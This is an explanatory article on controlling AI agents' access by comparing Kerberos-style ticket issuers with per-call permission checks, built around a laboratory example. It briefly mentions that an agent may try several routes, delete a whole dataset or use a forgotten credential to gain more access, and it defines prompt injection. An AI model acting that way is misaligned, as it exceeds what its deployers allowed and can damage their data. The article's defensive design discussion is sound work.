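# Kerberos-style ticket granting for AI agents: what a central ticket issuer adds to per-call permission checks

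## What are the two ways of controlling an AI agent's access?

AI agents need permission to read databases, send messages and start computing jobs, and whoever deploys them can control that access in two ways. One is for a central service to decide at the outset what the agent may reach and give it matching tickets. The other is to decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it. The first approach follows Kerberos, a protocol that lets users and programs prove who they are to services on a shared network. In Kerberos, a central server called the key distribution center (KDC) authenticates each user or program at login and then issues it tickets, which are credentials that expire after a set time and each work for one named service. Universities and companies have run Kerberos for decades with people and conventional software as the clients, and AI agents are a newer kind of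 client.

### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as "find out why last night's run failed", and chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. Nobody can therefore list its actions beforehand, as a programmer does when writing a conventional script. Each request the agent sends to an outside system, such as a database query, an email or the start of a compute job, is a tool call. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MCP as a consistent way for AI systems to find and use outside tools, data and services.

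*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and takes the tool call as its basic unit, because that is where a model's plan takes effect in the world. The review counts reads that look harmless as well as writes. It cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

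A principal is a person, program or machine that an administrator can name, authenticate and give permissions. Even a simple tool call tends to involve several principals: the employee who set the task, the company that deployed the agent, the agent itself, and perhaps a second agent to which the first has delegated part of the work. A credential is whatever a principal presents to support a claim about its identity or permissions, such as a password, key or ticket. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller also proves that it holds a matching key, which makes a stolen token harder to use.

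Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what they may do. A database can verify that a request came from a particular agent working for a particular employee and still have no grounds for letting that agent delete a table. A Kerberos ticket proves identity, and engineers build other systems on top to handle permissions. People often confuse the two, partly because "ticket" sounds like a permit. The broader term "ticket issuer" covers any central service that authenticates a principal and gives it expiring credentials for particular services, whether or not those credentials also carry permissions.

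Surapani and colleagues consider an agent's model unreliable at determining what it is authorized to do. They therefore hold that an authorization system should check the model's output, rather than treat its choice of action as permission.

### Where the decision happens

In the simplest arrangement, each tool server, the program that receives the agent's calls, keeps its own access rules and checks them on every call. The log store has a list of who may read which logs, the computing cluster has its quotas, and neither relies on another machine to decide whether to allow a call. But with four services, administrators have to maintain four sets of rules, probably in four formats, and change all of them to cut an agent off.

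A policy service keeps the access rules in one place. When a call arrives, the tool server (or a gateway in front of it) holds the request and sends the policy service a query, such as whether this agent, working for this user, may read this table now. It then allows or refuses the call based on the response. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification standardises the format of these queries, so tool servers from different makers can use the same policy service. An administrator can change a rule once, and the change applies to the next call that any server refers to the service. The drawback is that every call must wait for a second machine to respond.

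With a ticket issuer, access is decided at the start of the task, when the agent contacts the issuer. The issuer authenticates the agent, works out which services it may use and for what, and returns a ticket for each service, with an expiry time. The tickets are cryptographically protected, so a tool server can detect a forged or altered one without contacting another system. If the tickets carry permissions, together they can set a task ceiling, which is a limit on what the agent may do in one task, fixed before the agent starts work. The technique can also extend to agents that hand work to each other. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a scheme in which each handover carries a signed record of who authorised whom and with what scope, and any server can verify the whole chain offline.

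A tool server that accepts tickets still inspects the ticket at every call, but only to confirm a decision the issuer has already made. A per-call check here means a fresh decision to allow or refuse one tool call, made by the tool server from its own rules or by a policy service.

Network engineers named these alternatives long before language models. Vollbrecht et al. (2000), in *AAA Authorization Framework*, distinguish a "pull" sequence, in which the service fetches the authorization decision, from a "push" sequence, in which the client brings the decision to the service.

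Real systems combine the two arrangements. An agent may use a ticket to get into a database, which then applies its own rules about which rows the agent can see. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for agents, recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and also welcomes external services that make decisions on request. Surapani and colleagues suggest choosing controls according to risk. In their scheme, a narrow token is enough for low-risk reads, the server or gateway makes its own check on medium-risk operations, and a person approves payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

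The two arrangements differ in when someone decides whether to allow access, and in which machines must be reachable when the agent makes a call. They don't differ in how centralized they are, since a policy service is as central as a ticket issuer.

An access decision can only draw on what is known when it is made. Surapani and colleagues think approval before the work begins is weak for agents, because nobody yet knows which calls will follow and a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. That is a good argument for deciding late, but they also acknowledge that a late decision is no better than the facts available to it. If the only evidence about a call's purpose comes from the agent, the policy service is relying on the model it is supposed to govern, and checking six hundred calls may add little to checking once.

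Tickets handle outages better than per-call checks do. An agent with valid tickets can keep working while the issuer is offline, until the tickets expire. If the policy service that does per-call checks goes offline, each tool server has to either refuse calls or let them through unchecked.

### Why agents make the choice pressing

Access is harder to control for agents than for employees, who log in each morning and keep the same job for years, because an agent may exist for only minutes. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, which must be told apart for log entries to be meaningful. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. Most of those are probably ordinary service accounts and scripts, so the ratio mainly shows how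 many non-human identities companies already had, not how many agents they run.

Agents also make calls much faster than people do, and those calls are hard to predict. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may try several routes to its goal and cause unintended damage, such as deleting a whole dataset. Tight limits on access help, but NIST says an agent may still come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

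An agent often starts sub-agents and delegates parts of its task to them, and each needs some access of its own. The accepted principle is attenuation, which means narrowing a permission as it is passed on and never widening it. For example, a sub-agent that summarises files should not inherit the right to change them. Attenuation is hard to enforce. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a service verify a chain of several handovers.

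Finally, someone can make an agent follow their instructions by placing text in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. The agent's credentials remain valid while this happens, so authentication alone does not detect it.

### What organisations do at present

NIST spent much of 2026 collecting views on how to control agents' access. Much was still unsettled in February, when its concept paper by Booth and colleagues asked industry how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

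The August post draws on those comments and describes several problems with current practice. People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived API keys (secret strings that a service accepts from any caller) because that is often the quickest way to get a prototype running. Such a key typically opens everything the service offers, and it tends to end up in configuration files and logs where others can find it. If an agent works for 40 minutes with a key that is valid for a year, the key stays usable about 13,000 times longer than the agent needs it.

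NIST does not consider asking a person to approve each step a solution. Users who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading, as they already do with login prompts on their phones, so their approval is no longer evidence of what they intended.

The post gives no figures for how common these habits are, but Otsuka and colleagues quote figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them inherit a human user's credentials. These figures fit what NIST heard, but they are second-hand and practice is changing quickly, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

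NIST concludes that the pieces of a better system already exist. It names OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, along with methods for tying a token to its rightful holder. In September 2026, NIST (2026) followed up with final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Most of this concerns expiring credentials, so official advice is moving towards tickets of some kind. The August post leaves open how much of the access decision a tool server should make once it receives a ticket.

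### A running example

Suppose a machine-learning laboratory uses agents to investigate failed experiments. One agent spends 40 minutes on a failure and makes 600 tool calls to four services, an average of one call every four seconds. It searches the log store, queries a database of past results, reruns parts of the experiment on a GPU cluster (a pool of the processors used for training models) and reports to the research team through a messaging service.

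The laboratory runs 1,000 such agents at once, starting a new one whenever another finishes. Together they make 250 calls a second, and about 25 agents start every minute. The comparison below assumes that each agent logs in once and collects one ticket per service, and that the tickets last for the whole task.

| Arrangement | When the decision happens | What must be reachable during a call | Load in the example |
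|---|---|---|---|
| Tool servers' own rules | At each call | The tool server | 250 decisions a second, spread over four services |
| Policy service | At each call | The tool server and the policy service | 250 queries a second to the policy service |
| Ticket issuer | When the issuer grants a ticket | The tool server | About 2 requests a second to the issuer |

The issuer's load depends heavily on how long the tickets last. With ten-minute tickets, each agent needs sixteen instead of four, and the load rises to about 7 requests a second. In return, the laboratory gets a shorter revocation window, which is the time between a decision to withdraw access and the moment the last service stops allowing it.

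Even 250 queries a second is a modest load for a well-built service, so traffic alone gives the laboratory little reason to prefer tickets. The agent's dependence on a policy service is a more serious concern, because the agent needs an answer from it 600 times in 40 minutes and any of those calls can stall. With tickets that last the whole task, the agent needs the issuer only five times, all at the start. But those five exchanges happen before the agent has read any logs, when the laboratory knows least about what the agent will do.

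## How does Kerberos issue and check a ticket?

An agent that uses Kerberos logs in to the KDC once and receives a ticket-granting ticket, which is good only for requesting further tickets. It then asks the KDC for a service ticket for each service it needs and presents that ticket to the service. The KDC and the service don't need to exchange messages about the agent, because the KDC encrypts each ticket with a key that it shares with the service.

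### Where the design came from

Kerberos gets the idea of using a trusted third party to put two computers in touch from Needham and Schroeder's *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978). In their protocol, every computer shares a secret key with an authentication server. When computer A wants to reach computer B, the server creates a new key for the conversation and sends A two copies, one that A can decrypt and one that only B can. A forwards the second copy to B. B decrypts it and finds A's name beside the key, so B can identify the caller without having shared a secret with A beforehand.

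B's copy was vulnerable because nothing in it showed how old it was. Needham and Schroeder saw that an attacker might record the copy and send it again later, so they had B challenge A with a random number encrypted under the conversation key. This stops an attacker who has only recorded messages, but one who has also obtained an old conversation key can answer the challenge. In *Authentication Revisited*, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham acknowledge the criticism that such an attacker could impersonate A indefinitely.

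Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had proposed a remedy in 1981, in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*. They put the time inside the encrypted copy, which lets B reject an old one and makes the challenge unnecessary. Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* sets out their version in three messages, where the original took five. The change made the protocol depend on clocks, which Needham and Schroeder had deliberately avoided. Reusable tickets let clients authenticate repeatedly without a new request to the server each time, and Neuman and Stubblebine (1993), in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, argue that a protocol needs timestamps to allow this.

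MIT built Kerberos on these ideas for Project Athena, its campus computing network. *Kerberos Authentication and Authorization System* (Miller, Neuman and colleagues, 1988) explains that users had complete control of the workstations and could even replace the operating system, so a file server could not trust a workstation's report of who was using it. A prototype went into production in September 1986. From January 1987, Kerberos was Athena's only means of authenticating 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988, *Kerberos*).

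Work on Kerberos version 5 began in 1989. Neuman, Yu and colleagues (2005) specified it in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, also known as RFC 4120. They assume that an attacker can read, change and insert messages anywhere on the network.

### One long-term key for each principal

Every agent and every service first needs a long-term key that it shares with the KDC. A person's key comes from a password. Services normally have random keys, which an administrator installs on their machines, and an agent can have one too.

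Without a KDC, each agent would need a separate shared key for each service, so n agents and m services would need n × m keys. With a KDC, they need n + m, not counting the KDC's own key. For 1,000 agents and 50 services, that is 50,000 keys without a KDC and 1,050 with one. For Athena's users and servers, the totals are 325,000 and 5,065.

The difference matters more when principals come and go quickly. The example laboratory starts about 25 agents a minute. If each agent had its own identity and the laboratory had 50 services, it would have to set up 1,250 keys a minute without a KDC, but only 25 with one.

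This is a reason not to give every pair of principals its own secret, but Kerberos isn't the only alternative. In public-key cryptography, each principal has one public key and one secret key, and can use them with everyone. Needham and Schroeder described a public-key version of their protocol in the same paper. The original Kerberos design uses only shared secret keys, so the KDC holds a copy of every long-term key, which makes it an attractive target for theft. Later extensions allow public keys at login.

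### The three exchanges

Suppose the laboratory's agent starts at 14:00 and wants to query the database of past results. Kerberos uses three long-term keys here. The agent shares Ka with the KDC, and the database shares Kd with the KDC. Only the KDC holds Kg, the key of its ticket-granting service, which handles requests for further tickets.

The KDC also creates session keys, which are temporary keys shared by two principals. The agent shares Kag with the ticket-granting service and Kad with the database. In the table, {X}K means X encrypted under key K, and N1 and N2 are nonces, numbers that the agent uses only once. The notation is a simplified version of that in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service*, by Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o.

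| Exchange | Direction | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Agent → KDC | agent's name, ticket-granting service, N1 |
| Login | KDC → agent | {Kag, N1}Ka, {ticket-granting ticket}Kg |
| Service ticket | Agent → KDC | {agent's name, time}Kag, {ticket-granting ticket}Kg, database, N2 |
| Service ticket | KDC → agent | {Kad, N2}Kag, {service ticket}Kd |
| Presentation | Agent → database | {agent's name, time}Kad, {service ticket}Kd |

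**Login.** The agent sends its name, the name of the ticket-granting service and a nonce, all unencrypted. The KDC looks up Ka, generates Kag and puts a copy of it in the ticket-granting ticket, which it encrypts under Kg. It encrypts another copy of Kag, along with the nonce, under Ka, and sends this and the ticket to the agent. The agent decrypts the part encrypted under Ka and checks the nonce to confirm that the reply belongs to this request. It now holds Ka, Kag and a ticket that it cannot read. The KDC doesn't need to store Kag, because the agent will send it back inside the ticket.

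In the basic version of this exchange, the KDC replies without checking who is asking. An impostor can't decrypt the reply without Ka, but can test password guesses against it offline. Neuman and colleagues therefore strongly encourage pre-authentication, in which the client proves that it has its key before the KDC replies, usually by encrypting the current time under that key. Guessing mainly threatens people's passwords, so giving the agent a random key largely removes the threat.

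**Request for a service ticket.** The agent sends the KDC its ticket-granting ticket, the name of the database and an authenticator, which is a short record of the agent's name and the current time, encrypted under Kag. The KDC decrypts the ticket with Kg, finds Kag inside and uses it to decrypt the authenticator. If the names match and the time is recent, the KDC generates Kad and makes a service ticket containing Kad, encrypted under Kd. It sends the agent this ticket and a copy of Kad encrypted under Kag.

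This exchange does not use Ka. According to Miller and colleagues, that is the main reason for having a ticket-granting ticket. A user may not know at login which services the session will need, so without such a ticket the workstation would have to keep the user's long-term key in memory all day. With one, it can erase the key immediately after login. Nobody types a password for an agent, so the laboratory has to store Ka somewhere, though not necessarily with the agent. The program that launches agents could log in for each of them and hand over only the ticket-granting ticket and Kag.

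**Presentation.** The agent encrypts a new authenticator under Kad and sends it to the database with the service ticket. The database decrypts the ticket with Kd, takes out Kad and uses it to decrypt the authenticator. The agent and the database now both hold Kad and can use it to protect the rest of their conversation. The agent can also ask the database to prove its identity by returning the time from the authenticator, encrypted under Kad. The database can do this only if it has decrypted the ticket to get Kad.

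Ordinary code around the language model can handle all of these messages, so the model can request a database query without the keys appearing in the text it reads.

### What the ticket contains

The KDC encrypts all of a version 5 ticket except the format version, the name of the service and the realm that issued the ticket, which anyone can read. A realm is the set of principals that one organisation's KDC manages. A server with several identities needs the readable fields to choose the right key.

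| Encrypted field | Use |
|---|---|
| Client's name and realm | Identifies the caller |
| Session key | Decrypts the authenticator |
| Time of login | Lets a service refuse a client that logged in too long ago |
| Start and expiry times | Limit when the ticket works |
| Latest renewal time (optional) | Limits how far the KDC can extend the ticket |
| Network addresses (optional) | Limit where the client can use the ticket from |
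| Realms involved | Show which other organisations helped to authenticate the client |
| Flags | Record options such as renewal and delegation |
| Authorization data (optional) | Carries restrictions on what the client may do |

A ticket's standard fields don't describe the agent's task or the query it is about to make, so the database must decide separately whether to allow that query.

A service ticket can't expire later than the ticket-granting ticket used to obtain it. Neuman and colleagues recommend a maximum lifetime of one day and a minimum of five minutes. MIT's *Ticket management* gives ten hours as the default on many systems. That suits a working day but is 15 times as long as the example agent's 40-minute task, so the laboratory could reasonably set one hour instead.

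### How the database checks a ticket on its own

The database can verify the ticket without contacting the KDC because only the KDC and the database hold Kd. If the ticket decrypts properly, the KDC must have made it, because the database didn't. If an attacker without Kd alters the encrypted part, the ticket will fail an integrity check.

Anyone watching the network can copy a ticket, so the authenticator supplies the evidence that the sender is the agent. To make an authenticator, the sender must have Kad. The KDC sent Kad to the agent only encrypted with Kag, and had sent Kag only encrypted with Ka. So the sender either is the agent that logged in or has obtained a session key from it. This makes a Kerberos ticket closer to a sender-constrained token than to a bearer token.

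A ticket copied from the network is therefore useless without its session key, which never crosses the network unencrypted. Someone who breaks into the agent's machine can usually get both, because tickets and their session keys are usually stored together. MIT's documentation warns that a thief who takes tickets from a computer can pose as their owner until the tickets expire. A stolen long-term key is worse because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the thief can use it until an administrator changes the key and every ticket already issued under it has expired.

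Early versions of Kerberos put the client's network address in each ticket to make stolen tickets harder to use. Many networks now translate addresses, so the address in the ticket often doesn't match the one the service sees. Neuman and colleagues recommend that KDCs and services allow tickets without addresses. They add that even when a ticket contained an address, a thief could still use it from the compromised machine.

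### Replays and clocks

An attacker might also copy the ticket and authenticator together and send both again. This attack, called a replay, requires no keys. To defend against it, the database checks the time in the authenticator and checks the authenticator against a record of those it has already accepted.

Suppose the agent's clock reads 14:06:10 when it sends its request, and the database's clock reads 14:07:40 when the request arrives. The 90-second difference is within the five minutes that services typically allow, so the database accepts the request and adds an entry to its replay cache, a list of recently seen authenticators. The entry includes the client's name and the authenticator's timestamp to the microsecond. If an attacker sends the same ticket and authenticator again at 14:08, the database finds the matching entry and rejects the request. By 14:20 the database may have deleted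 the entry, but the authenticator is now nearly 14 minutes old and fails the time check.

The time limit keeps the list short. Without it, the database would have to store every authenticator for as long as its ticket was valid. If the laboratory's 250 calls a second were spread evenly over the four services and each call carried its own authenticator, each service would receive about 19,000 authenticators in five minutes, which is easy to store.

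For this to work, the clocks must roughly agree. If the database allows a five-minute difference, it will reject requests from an agent whose machine is six minutes slow, even if the agent's tickets are valid and its keys are correct. An attacker who can turn back the database's clock can make old authenticators look fresh, so Neuman and colleagues require clock synchronisation to be protected. The same tolerance applies to expiry, so the database may accept a ticket that expires at 15:00 until 15:05. The extra five minutes are trivial for a ten-hour ticket but extend a ten-minute ticket by half.

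If the database restarts and loses its replay cache, it has to refuse all requests until the five minutes have passed, which is an eighth of the example agent's working time. If the laboratory runs the database on several machines under one name and key, they must share the cache, or an attacker could replay to one machine a request that another had accepted. An agent that retries a failed call should send a new authenticator each time. An agent that makes several calls at once should give each authenticator a different timestamp, because two with exactly the same timestamp will look like a replay.

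A service can do without the cache if it has another suitable protection, such as sending each caller a fresh challenge. Kohl and colleagues report that MIT's own early software, version 4, omitted the cache, which they describe as hard to implement properly. Whether a particular tool server detects replays therefore depends on its software as well as on the protocol.

### How much of the conversation the check covers

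The example agent makes 600 calls to four services, but the services may check its tickets only four times, because many applications use Kerberos only to open a connection. Neuman and colleagues warn that this check doesn't establish that later messages came from the same principal unless the application protects those messages. Without that protection, an attacker who can insert messages into the connection could add their own query.

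Steiner and colleagues describe three levels of protection and let the application's developer choose among them. A service can authenticate only the start of a connection, as Athena's network file system did. The client can also attach to every message a checksum that depends on the session key, which lets the service detect forged or altered messages. Or the client and the service can encrypt every message as well, which also keeps the contents private. Authenticating only the start is a poor choice for an agent that sends hundreds of calls over one long connection, unless something else, such as an encrypted channel tied to the Kerberos login, protects the later messages.

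Even the strongest level establishes only who sent each call and that nobody changed it on the way. The service has to add a per-call permission check as a separate step.

The agent can spread its five requests to the KDC over the task. For example, it can request the ticket for the GPU cluster 20 minutes in, when it first decides to rerun something. It then reuses that ticket until it expires, making a new authenticator for each use.

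### Tickets across organisations

Suppose a university works with the laboratory, and one of the university's agents needs the results database. Kerberos offers cross-realm authentication so that the laboratory doesn't have to register every visiting agent with its own KDC. The administrators of the two KDCs agree on a secret key, called an inter-realm key, and each registers the other's ticket-granting service as a principal.

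The university's agent logs in to its home realm as usual. It then asks the university's KDC for a ticket-granting ticket that the laboratory's KDC will accept. The university's KDC encrypts this ticket under the inter-realm key. The agent presents it to the laboratory's KDC, which decrypts it and issues a service ticket for the database. The service ticket lists the university as the agent's home realm. The laboratory never needs a key or a record for the agent itself.

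Such a ticket gives the database limited information. Miller and colleagues discuss a user from MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science who wants an Athena service. The ticket means only that Athena's KDC accepts the identity supplied by the user's home KDC, and the service decides whether that is enough. The example laboratory would likewise depend on the university to register its agents properly and keep their keys safe.

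Keys between organisations multiply just as keys between agents and services do. Version 4 needed one for every pair of realms, so 20 organisations all working together would need 190 keys. Version 5 lets realms form a hierarchy, where each realm shares a key with the one above it and with those directly below. If the 20 organisations are all directly under one common realm, they need only 20 keys, and a request goes up to the common realm and back down.

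The longer route requires trust in every KDC along it. Each ticket therefore lists the realms involved, and the service should reject the ticket unless it trusts all of them. Each KDC adds the name of the realm before it, so a malicious KDC can't leave out its own realm, but it can still remove the names of others.

The list includes only the organisations that helped to authenticate the agent. It doesn't show whether that agent was working for another agent, so cross-realm tickets don't supply the verifiable chain of handovers that Otsuka and colleagues found missing from deployed standards.

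## Does a Kerberos ticket grant permission or only prove identity?

A Kerberos ticket only proves identity. The specification by Neuman and colleagues says that Kerberos does not provide authorization by itself, and that a service should not treat a ticket as permission to use the service. In an ordinary installation, any registered principal can get a ticket to any registered service from the KDC. The laboratory's agent could therefore obtain a valid ticket for the payroll system, and the payroll system would have to deny it access.

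An administrator could try to move that decision into the KDC by modifying it to refuse payroll tickets to agents. Neuman and colleagues advise services not to rely on such a check. A caller could bypass it if the payroll system also accepts another kind of login, such as a password, or tickets from a second KDC that has no such rule. If the payroll system looks up each caller's permissions itself, it still checks callers who use either route.

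The simplest way to do this is for each service to keep its own access list, but this is difficult with so many agents. At 25 new agents a minute, the laboratory starts 36,000 a day, and it might want to reuse their names. But if the database still lists an agent that finished yesterday, a new agent with the same name inherits its rights. Neuman and colleagues therefore tell administrators not to reuse names in the short term. The laboratory needs a way to give an agent permissions without adding its name to four lists.

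### Restricted proxies

*Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (Neuman, 1993) describes a method that Neuman designed for version 5 of Kerberos. The method uses proxies, which are tokens that let one principal act with another's rights. A user can already do this by handing over their own credentials, but then anyone who obtains those credentials can do everything the user can. A restricted proxy carries conditions on its use.

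Suppose a researcher wants the agent to read one table in the results database. The researcher's program generates a new key, called the proxy key, and puts it in a certificate with the restriction "read the results table only". It signs the certificate and sends it to the agent, along with a protected copy of the proxy key. In Kerberos, the program signs by encrypting the certificate with the session key that the researcher shares with the database. It also sends the researcher's ticket for the database, which contains that session key. The database can check everything without contacting the KDC. It runs the agent's query with the researcher's rights, within the restriction.

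Neuman distinguishes two kinds of proxy. Anyone who has the certificate and the proxy key can use a bearer proxy. The holder proves that it has the key without sending it, as with a Kerberos session key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. This makes a bearer proxy safer than a bearer token. A delegate proxy lists the principals that may use it, and the agent must also log in to the database under its own name.

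The agent can pass a bearer proxy to a sub-agent with tighter limits. Suppose the sub-agent needs only the rows for run 812:

| Handover | Certificate | Signed with | Key handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to agent | Read the results table only; contains K1 | Researcher's session key | K1 |
| Agent to sub-agent | Read rows for run 812 only; contains K2 | K1 | K2 |

The sub-agent sends the database both certificates and proves that it has K2. The database verifies the researcher's certificate, takes K1 from it, uses K1 to verify the agent's certificate, and applies both restrictions. The sub-agent can't escape the tighter limit by leaving out the agent's certificate, because it would then have to prove that it had K1, which it never received. This enforces attenuation cryptographically. Macaroons, a later token format, also chain restrictions.

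Neuman contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Karen Sollins, in which the service had to contact the authentication server to verify a chain. Neuman's chains don't require that, but a chain of bearer proxies doesn't identify the agents that passed it on. With delegate proxies, each intermediary signs the next certificate under its own identity, which leaves an audit trail. A laboratory could use that trail to find out which of its agents started a job, but every sub-agent would need its own identity.

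### A server that issues permissions

A researcher is unlikely to write a certificate for each table an agent may need. Neuman gives this work to an authorization server, which keeps the rules centrally and issues restricted proxies in its own name. The agent could use one to read the results table as follows:

1. The agent authenticates to the authorization server and asks to read the table.
2. The authorization server consults its rules. If they allow the request, it returns a certificate that permits only this operation and a proxy key encrypted for the agent.
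3. The agent sends the certificate to the database and proves that it has the proxy key.
4. The database verifies the certificate and runs the query.

The database has to trust the authorization server beforehand. Its access list grants that server the widest access any agent might need, and each agent receives only a narrow part of that access. One entry on the list can therefore cover all 36,000 agents a day. The database can also list some local users directly and rely on the authorization server only for agents.

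Here the credential does carry permission, and the authorization server is a ticket issuer in the broad sense.

### Restrictions that suit agents

Neuman describes several types of restriction. Five of them are especially useful for agents:

| Restriction | Effect | Use in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Grantee | Only named principals may use the proxy | Another agent can't use a credential it finds in a log |
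| Issued-for | Only named servers may accept the proxy | The messaging service refuses a credential meant for the database |
| Authorized | Lists the permitted objects and, optionally, the operations on each | The agent may read the results table but not delete it |
| Accept-once | The server accepts the proxy one time only | The agent may start one rerun on the GPU cluster |
| Limit-restriction | Applies other restrictions only at named servers | The database ignores limits on GPU jobs |

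To enforce single use, the server stores an identifier from the proxy until the proxy expires, much as a bank records a cheque number. If the agent starts a GPU job but the reply gets lost, a retry with the same proxy will fail, so the agent has to find out whether the job started before it asks for another. That is inconvenient, but it stops a confused agent from launching the same expensive job ten times with one credential.

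The grantee restriction can also require several named principals to take part. The laboratory could require both the agent and a researcher to present credentials before anyone deletes a dataset. Neuman also proposes quotas and accounting servers, which limit how much of a resource a principal may use.

### How Kerberos carries restrictions

In Kerberos version 5, tickets and authenticators both have an authorization-data field that can hold restrictions. Neuman and colleagues say the field's name has confused people and that "restrictions" would have been better. Whoever holds a ticket can add entries to this field when requesting another ticket, so an ordinary entry must never increase the holder's rights, or the agent could give itself permission to delete the table.

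When the KDC uses a ticket-granting ticket to issue a service ticket, it normally copies the entries from the first into the second. It copies even those it doesn't understand, unless they are marked as mandatory for the KDC. Application developers can therefore invent new restrictions without waiting for the laboratory to upgrade its KDC. This is safe only because the service named in the ticket checks the entries later.

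A service that finds a type of entry it doesn't recognise must reject the login. Suppose an entry in the agent's ticket lets the agent read only run 812, but the database's software predates that type of restriction. If the database ignored the entry, the agent could read every run. The database therefore rejects the ticket, and the agent has no access until someone updates the software. Services can ignore an entry they don't recognise if the issuer has placed it in a wrapper called "if relevant", so the laboratory should never put an essential limit there.

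Neuman and colleagues warn that many programs built to the previous version of the specification break this rule by ignoring unknown entries. Before relying on restrictions, the laboratory should send each service a ticket with a made-up restriction and check that the service refuses it.

Some entries add rights, for instance by certifying that a user belongs to a group. Kerberos puts these in a separate container that the KDC protects with a checksum, computed with a key it shares with the service. The service can then tell that the KDC, not the user, added the entries. A service that doesn't understand this container may ignore it, because at worst the user gets too little access.

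### Group memberships in Microsoft's tickets

Windows networks routinely use such certified information. Microsoft created the privilege attribute certificate (PAC) to supply the authorization data that Kerberos lacks. The PAC is part of the ticket and contains the user's group memberships, profile information and policy information. When a user logs in, the KDC looks up the user's groups and writes their identifiers into the PAC. The server that receives the ticket compares those identifiers with its own access lists.

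Brown, in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003*, says this saves the server a trip across the network to a separate authorization service. It also spares developers from working out a user's full group membership by hand, which would be very hard because groups can contain other groups and come from several domains (Microsoft's term for realms). The KDC signs the information because a dishonest service could otherwise raise a user's rights on the computer where the service runs, as Microsoft's *Why Authorization Data Is Signed* explains.

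With a PAC, the laboratory could put its agents in one group and let that group read the results table, instead of adding an entry for each agent. But an agent investigating run 812 would have the same access as one investigating run 813. Group membership describes a principal's standing role, which suits employees, but it does not set a task ceiling. The database's access list still decides what the group may do, and the PAC supplies information for that decision.

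### Three ways to act for a researcher

An agent may also need to use a researcher's rights, for instance to read experiments that only that researcher's team can see. It could do so with a forwarded ticket-granting ticket, a proxy ticket or Microsoft's constrained delegation. These differ mainly in which services the agent can reach and who chooses those services.

**Forwarding the ticket-granting ticket.** The researcher logs in and requests a ticket-granting ticket marked forwardable. The researcher's program uses it to request a second ticket-granting ticket for the agent's machine, then sends that ticket and its session key to the agent. The agent can then ask the KDC for a ticket to the database in the researcher's name. Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview* points out that this mechanism doesn't stop the agent from requesting tickets to other services. The agent could reach the researcher's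 email and payroll records as well as the four services it needs.

Windows 2000 offered this kind of delegation for services an administrator had marked as trusted. According to Brown, very few organisations used it. Anyone who broke into such a service gained all the credentials users had delegated to it, and its local administrator could misuse them too. A machine that runs agents for many researchers would be an equally attractive target.

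**The researcher can give the agent a proxy ticket for one service.** The researcher's program asks the KDC for a ticket to the database that works from the agent's machine, then sends it to the agent with the ticket's session key. The agent can't exchange this ticket for others. In an example from Neuman and colleagues, a print server needs to read a user's file. The user gives it a proxy ticket for the file server and adds the file's name as a restriction, so the print server can't read anything else. The researcher could limit the agent to one table in the same way.

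The drawback is that the researcher's program must request every ticket. If the agent decides after 20 minutes that it needs the GPU cluster, it has to ask that program for a ticket, and the program may no longer be running. The researcher could hand over tickets for all four services at the start, but would have to know in advance which services the agent will need.

**Constrained delegation.** Microsoft's extension, also called S4U2proxy, lets the agent obtain tickets on the researcher's behalf without the researcher's ticket-granting ticket. Strictly, it is the service running the agent that does this:

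1. The researcher presents a ticket to the agent service in the usual way.
2. The agent service sends that ticket to the KDC as evidence, proves its own identity, and asks for a ticket to the database in the researcher's name.
3. The KDC checks whether an administrator has allowed the agent service to delegate to the database.
4. If so, the KDC issues the ticket, and the database treats the agent's request as coming from the researcher.

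The administrator could put the laboratory's four services on the list. The agent could then get a GPU ticket 20 minutes into the task without contacting the researcher, but the KDC would refuse it a ticket for payroll. MIT Kerberos has supported the extension since release 1.8, according to K5Wiki's *Projects/Services4User*.

| | Forwarded ticket-granting ticket | Proxy ticket | Constrained delegation |
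|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the services | The agent | The researcher's program | An administrator |
| What the agent can reach | Every service open to the researcher | One service per ticket | Services on the administrator's list |
| How the agent gets a ticket for another service | Asks the KDC | Asks the researcher's program | Asks the KDC, which checks the list |

None of these methods limits the agent's operations by default. If the researcher is allowed to delete the results table, an agent that can access the database in the researcher's name can delete it too. To prevent this, someone has to add a restriction that the database can enforce.

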